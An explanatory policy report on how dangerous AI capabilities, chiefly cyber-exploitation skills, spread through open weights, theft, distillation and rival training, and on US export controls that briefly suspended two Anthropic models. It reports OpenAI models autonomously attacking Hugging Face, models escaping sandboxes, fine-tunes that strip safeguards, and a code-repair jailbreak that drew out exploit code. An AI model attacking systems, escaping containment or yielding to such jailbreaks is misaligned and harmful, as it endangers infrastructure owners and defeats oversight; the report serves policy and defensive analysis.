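# Governance gaps in controlling the distribution of dangerous AI capabilities: laws, international agreements and technical safeguards

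## What does it mean to control the distribution of a dangerous AI capability?

Controlling the distribution of a dangerous AI capability means deciding who may build, use, sell or copy an AI model that could help people do harm on a large scale, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Governments try to do this through laws, export controls and international agreements, while the companies that build the models use security measures and limits on their customers. This differs from controlling a weapon or a machine because the same capability can reach a new user through a website, a downloaded file, a theft or a second company's own research, and a measure that blocks one of these routes may not block the others.

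### Models and their weights

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks, such as answering questions or writing computer code. It contains a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly in response to the model's mistakes, so the finished weights store what the model has learned.

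*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, often by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They also use this stage to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes computing power ("compute"), but nobody has to repeat the training, which is why much of the argument about control concerns the weights.

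The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests to those computers through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can therefore keep records, filter requests and answers, and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and fine-tune them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many such releases leave out the training data or code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The weights are still enough for anyone who only wants to use the model or alter its abilities.

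### Which capabilities are dangerous

Most of the concern is about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape the control of the people responsible for them. The evidence differs a good deal between these areas. Part of the evidence on biological weapons comes from inconclusive tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. There is at least one concrete case of loss of control. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, OpenAI models acting on their own attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026.

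The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's developers, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to take over or damage a system. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a new model from Anthropic, the US company where they work. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and check its guesses. The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. Working from flaws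 in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic did not train the model for this skill. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That makes the skill harder to control, because a company cannot easily leave it out of a model that is good at programming, and other companies' models may well acquire it too once they are good enough at programming.

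The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), ran a later version of Mythos Preview against two simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed the second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The simulations have no active defenders, so the results apply mainly to poorly guarded systems. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported a further improvement in November.

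### Five routes of spread

An ability like this can reach new hands in five ways, and they differ most in what the original developer can undo.

| Route | What the new user obtains | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the developer's computers | Yes, by closing accounts or switching the model off; the user keeps the answers already received |
| Published weights | The whole model, to run and alter | No |
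| Theft of weights | The whole model, in the thief's hands | No |
| Distillation | Another model with some of the first one's abilities | No; the developer can only refuse further answers |
| Independent training | A separate model with a similar ability | It has nothing to withdraw |

A developer gives up the most control by publishing a model's weights. It permanently loses the means to detect misuse, repair safeguards, choose who has access and recall the model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight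 AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. However, the largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and alter, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier releases to lie mainly with well-resourced groups.

Theft puts the same file into fewer hands, but the public, and perhaps the developer, may never hear of it.

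In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate its answers, which requires no break-in. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Even so, hosting a model does not fully contain its capabilities, because any customer can save the answers.

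### Where control can act

Someone can intervene at five points before a dangerous AI capability causes harm: the chips, the training run, the decision to release the model, access to it, and its use.

Early policy relied heavily on controlling chips, and *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why. Advanced chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government can detect them, count them and deny them to a buyer more easily than it could an algorithm. Control over training also relies on compute, since a law can impose duties on a developer once a training run passes a set amount. At release, the developer chooses whether to publish the weights, offer the model only as a service, or hold it back, and a regulator may influence that choice. Access controls determine which customers may use a hosted model. Some companies reserve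 a stronger or less restricted version for approved users, an arrangement known as vetted access. The last stage is control of use, through filters, monitoring and bans.

Kembery already doubted in 2024 that the emphasis on chips would last, citing an estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every 8.4 months. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation and methods for spreading training over several data centres have since made many projects less dependent on one large installation.

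Controls on access and use have a different weakness. Request limits, account checks and monitoring work only if the user must go through the developer's computers. In a critique of European rules, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that someone with a copy of the weights does not need to. Control over published models therefore depends on the earlier points, above all the decision to release.

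### What counts as a governance gap

A governance gap exists when a dangerous AI capability can spread by a route that no binding rule covers, or when the rule covering that route is not enforced, does not apply across borders or takes effect too late.

The simplest governance gap is a missing rule. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a company may publish the weights of an advanced model, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous. Other rules exist but don't work in practice. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. A licence is a private contract, but a public rule is also hard to enforce when nobody can see who is running the model.

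National borders make control harder because the people who build, copy and misuse a model may live under different governments. In July 2026 US officials complained to Chinese regulators about the distillation of American models. The Chinese side defended the technique as standard practice and, by a US official's account in the AsiaOne article, made no concrete commitments. Acting too late is a problem specific to things that people can copy, because an order to take down a set of weights does not remove copies already on private machines.

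### One capability on five routes

The ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws has already spread by some of these routes, and a different party can stop it on each one.

Under hosted access, the developer decides who can use a model. Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview at first only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before others had the same ability. The US government's action against the company in June 2026 raised the question of when the state can make such a choice instead.

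A capability is harder to control once a model's weights are published. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The two institutes could measure the ability, but the decision to publish the weights lay with Moonshot, subject to whatever authority the Chinese government chose to use. Now that the weights are out,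 stronger safeguards in the original model would be of little help, because users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent them, as CAISI observed about another Chinese model.

Anthropic's own security is the main barrier against theft of the Mythos weights. Police and courts could pursue a thief afterwards, but a conviction would not recover the stolen copies.

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, including Moonshot. Resellers supply the accounts, and when Anthropic bans one, another replaces it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named six firms and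 stated that Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to train Kimi K3. The skills it lists for Moonshot include software engineering and mathematics but not writing exploits, though this offers little reassurance if the ability to write exploits develops from general coding ability. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic can refuse service to accounts it detects, but distillation itself is not illegal, so a government that wants to stop it has to rely on some other legal wrong, such as theft of intellectual property.

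The capability spread fastest through independent training. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The software blogger Willison (2026) noted that by 30 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available and AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's restraint did not bind OpenAI, so only OpenAI itself, a government with power over it, or an agreement binding both companies could have kept the capability from a wider public.

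### Why many people want wide distribution

Controlling distribution is difficult because wide distribution also has benefits. Tse and colleagues make the fullest case for open weights, but they have a stake in it because their framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models that is also one of the six firms in the American advisory. People with no such interest support several of their points.

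Research is the least contested reason for releasing a model's weights. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and AISI's Model Transparency team relies on such access. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims about its product. The economic argument is that small firms can build on a free model without paying for the training, which weakens a few rich companies' hold on the market. This is plausible, but Özcan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the argument, concede that few studies have measured the effect. They infer it largely from the older record of open-source software.

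Open models also give their users independence. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patient records on its own machines, and no supplier can alter or retire that copy. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can fine-tune a model for themselves. Governments outside the United States and China can use open models to avoid depending on either country for access.

The disagreement is deepest over defence, because the same skills can be used to break software or repair it. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that OpenAI used a cyber model to find and patch nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel. This supports giving defenders the capability, but does not by itself show that the weights must be public. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to showing that, since the company used open-weight models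 to fight it off. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who run such models on their own infrastructure can respond faster and depend less on a handful of suppliers.

Even so, they grant that the benefits do not settle whether a company should publish any particular frontier model, and they want developers to set stricter danger limits for open releases than for closed ones. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. On this view, delay is valuable even if the capability eventually spreads. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and put it at four to seven months for cyber skills. Defenders have a lot to do in that time. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched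 fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

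## How fast do capabilities spread beyond the first developer?

The best open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measures and what they test. A rival's closed model can catch up faster. Within a few weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. But the open-weight lag matters more for control, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are published.

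### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by giving both the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. The time since that date is the capability lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

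In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, using a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this figure. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the newest closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

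The government institutes get similar results. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, combines two comparisons. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

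### Why the estimates differ

Timing explains part of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag measured on any one day therefore depends on where that day falls in the release cycle.

Epoch AI avoided this by averaging over many days, and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in general ability by a mean of four months between January and May 2026. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

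These methods measure the lag from when closed models first passed the open-weight model's level, but the wait for an open equivalent of a particular closed model can be much longer. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. K2.6 was five months behind when counted from Gemini 3 Pro, but it came out eight months after GPT-5, and the open-weight models that Moonshot and Z.AI had released earlier that year scored slightly below GPT-5. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, defenders estimating how long a new closed model's abilities will stay closed should probably expect something nearer eight months than five.

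The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Open models were four to six months behind closed models on benchmarks whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI sees the same tendency and suggests that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measured the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

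| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average over five months | 4 months; 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
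| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

These figures exclude the time a developer keeps a model to itself before releasing it, which may be months. The full delay between a capability's first appearance and its open publication is therefore longer, by an amount that outsiders don't know.

### What a score leaves out

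An average score can hide whether a model can take control of a target, which is the step an attacker cares about. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% at developing exploits and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the target program, and K3 never took control of the target. Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI's index also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

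Headline results also tend to obscure reliability. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. One success in several attempts is enough for a criminal who can keep trying against many targets, but it is much less useful to someone who has one target and must avoid setting off an alarm. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

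### Why the same capability gets cheaper

The lag applies to companies that can afford to train a model near the frontier. Others join them as the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls. Better algorithms lower that cost by getting the same result from less compute. Many recent models, for example, use only part of their network at a time. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights but activates 22 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. Newer chips do more operations per dollar. Data also gets cheaper, because other people have already collected and cleaned much of it and existing models can generate training examples.

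The estimate Kembery cited in 2024, that the necessary compute halves every 8.4 months, amounts to a 2.7-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's newer data allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and scored 126 on the general index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 133 in December 2024 with less than a sixth of the training compute. That implies a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, or somewhat more because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher.

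Other pairs of models give much steeper falls in the compute needed to reach a given score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 both scored 142, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about an eighth of the compute. Algorithms did not improve eightfold in three months; some developers are more efficient than others at any given time, and the compute estimates for closed models are uncertain. Followers also have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it.

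These savings compound. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, one that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million after log(100)/log(r) years. That is 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year and two years if it falls tenfold. Savings from algorithms and chips multiply, so if algorithms cut the necessary compute 2.7-fold a year and each dollar bought 30% more compute each year, the cost would fall 3.5-fold a year and the drop to $1 million would take about 3.7 years.

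The price of using a capability can fall faster still. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and would have paid $6.12 at advertised prices with GLM-5.2, released four months later. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months apart, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These are the prices users pay, but they are a poor guide to training costs because they include whatever profit or subsidy a company chooses.

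### Who benefits from falling costs

Leading developers may keep their advantage even as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that cheaper training has two effects at once. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the richest developer, can train a better model with the same money (the performance effect).

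If costs fall a hundredfold, a company with $1 million can build what used to cost $100 million, while a company with $100 million can build what would have cost $10 billion. The small company has caught up with the old frontier, but the large one is still ahead and will usually be the first to encounter a new danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and governments to use the time before access becomes wide to prepare for it.

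A leading developer's advantage offers more protection when the harm depends on the gap between models than when it depends on what one model can do by itself. In cybersecurity, a defender with a stronger model may be able to find and repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker one can use them. But a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous if a better model existed elsewhere, unless the better model helped people detect or treat the disease. A lasting advantage also depends on more compute continuing to improve useful abilities. If returns level off for a particular skill, the followers catch up and stay level.

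Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Despite this disparity, the best Chinese open-weight model lags by only three months. Engineering skill explains part of this, and American officials believe that distillation explains more.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer first chooses which skills to copy and collects questions that exercise them, such as programming problems. It sends the questions to the model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any working included with them. It then discards bad answers. For code, the developer can automate this step by running each program and keeping those that pass a test.

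The developer then fine-tunes the student on what remains. Given a question x, the student predicts the teacher's answer y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual next token. When the sum is low, the student tends to produce what the teacher would have produced, including on new questions of a similar kind. Outside customers usually see only the teacher's text, but a company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible token, which contain more information than the text alone.

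Finally, the developer tests the student and collects more answers in the areas where it is weak. The developer may also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, so the student improves by practice as well as imitation.

Distillation is cheaper than discovery because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out how to produce good answers. It still needs a capable student model, and it mainly transfers the skills that the teacher was asked about. The Decoder suggested that this could explain Kimi K3's strong general results and weak cyber scores, since Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar work. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed more broadly that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models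 are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3's later results lend this view some support, since Z.AI seems to have produced a strong cyber model even if it did use distillation.

### The dispute over distillation

The public dispute began in January 2025, when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. During peer review of their *Nature* paper on R1, published that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their base model had been trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text.

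The accusations in 2026 were more specific. Anthropic published its count of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. Three US agencies repeated the charge in their September advisory. Distillation is standard practice, as the Chinese reply said, but the reply did not address the fraudulent accounts.

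Account records can show that a company collected a model's answers on a large scale, but not how much those answers improved the company's own model. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models. Estimates of how much American developers have lost to distillation are therefore closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

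Since distillation is legal, a developer's most direct claim is breach of contract, because the large American companies' terms of service forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. But a contract claim needs a defendant within reach of a court, and the accounts may belong to resellers. A copyright claim is doubtful because US law requires a human author, and a model wrote the answers. Trade secret law is hard to apply to answers that the developer sells to the public, although the claim could be stronger if the customer used deception to get them. Using false identities or evading access limits may break laws on fraud or computer misuse, but those laws would cover only how a company got the answers. They would not prohibit a similar model trained on answers obtained honestly.

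### Why misuse may spread more slowly than scores

People who can download a published model may lack the hardware to run it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card, and few criminals own a machine with that much memory.

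People who lack the hardware to run a model can rent it, or pay a company that already hosts the model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were matching the performance of frontier models within a year.

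Skill and motive may delay misuse for longer. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers clearly use AI for tasks such as improving phishing messages and cloning websites, but saw no rise in their use of previously unknown software flaws. Sanabria's explanation is that opportunistic criminals make enough money from years-old flaws in software that nobody has updated, and won't do extra work until they have to.

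That explanation is plausible, but it is less reassuring if AI also makes known flaws easier to exploit. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 examined security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It identified what each fix repaired and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. An attacker using this method doesn't need to discover a new flaw but must act before users receive the update.

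By late October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, people had begun to call a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October". Lambert took this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, since defenders who use AI to look for flaws also produce them, and Lambert read the strain on emergency response teams partly as evidence that the system was working. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month is also ambiguous, because the cryptocurrency industry had suffered large thefts long before capable AI models existed.

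Biological and chemical weapons face a further barrier because a model supplies only information. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones it was given. But someone who gets a correct answer still has to obtain the organism or the chemicals, find equipment, and do laboratory work that often fails even with good instructions. A software exploit, by contrast, is text, and a model that can write one can often run it too. The delay between rising test scores and real harm is therefore likely to be much shorter in cybersecurity than in biology.

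## Can the US government stop a model from being released?

No federal statute explicitly empowers the US government to approve or forbid the release of an AI model, yet in June 2026 officials held back new models from two leading companies. The Commerce Department used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Anthropic responded by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Both companies are American and run their models on computers they control, so they could comply at once. The US government has less leverage over a Chinese developer, and one that publishes its weights cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

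### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer systems, for example through a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3 covers new models, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it the most consequential part for AI developers.

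Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but developers cannot run the classified tests themselves.

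The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no minimum period of government access, and the partners may get the model well before the public does.

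The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what agencies can build on Section 3, but Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give them. Commerce therefore kept its powers over exports, and it used them ten days later. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for ignoring the disclaimer.

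In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, identified several weaknesses in the voluntary approach. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. If it works as intended, it will also bring sensitive details about the most capable models into federal computer systems, making those systems a more attractive target.

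### CAISI's tests

CAISI already had agreements to test models before release. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the Trump administration renamed the institute and was expected to refocus it on accelerating AI, but the testing continued.

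On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it has national security testing agreements. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

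These agreements give the government information but no power to block a release. NIST describes their purpose as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not require anyone to publish test results. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how often a test has changed a company's plans.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Axios reported that one director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Testers who answer to the White House may not be impartial if the White House has an interest in whether a particular company may launch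 the product they are testing.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell an individual company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for specific exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, but not US permanent residents.

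Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that the letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 had identified some vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

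Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published evidence of its own. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the jailbreak in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not show that Fable 5 was safe from a better jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thinks someone probably will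 eventually. Officials who agreed might reasonably worry more about the abilities the safeguards were meant to block than about the particular flaws Amazon reported. But, as Anthropic objected, the same reasoning would justify withdrawing every frontier model, since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore access for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic could give it to a short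 list of known users.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on the jailbreak. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

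On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

On 30 June, the day Commerce withdrew the controls, Anthropic also announced four commitments:

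- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

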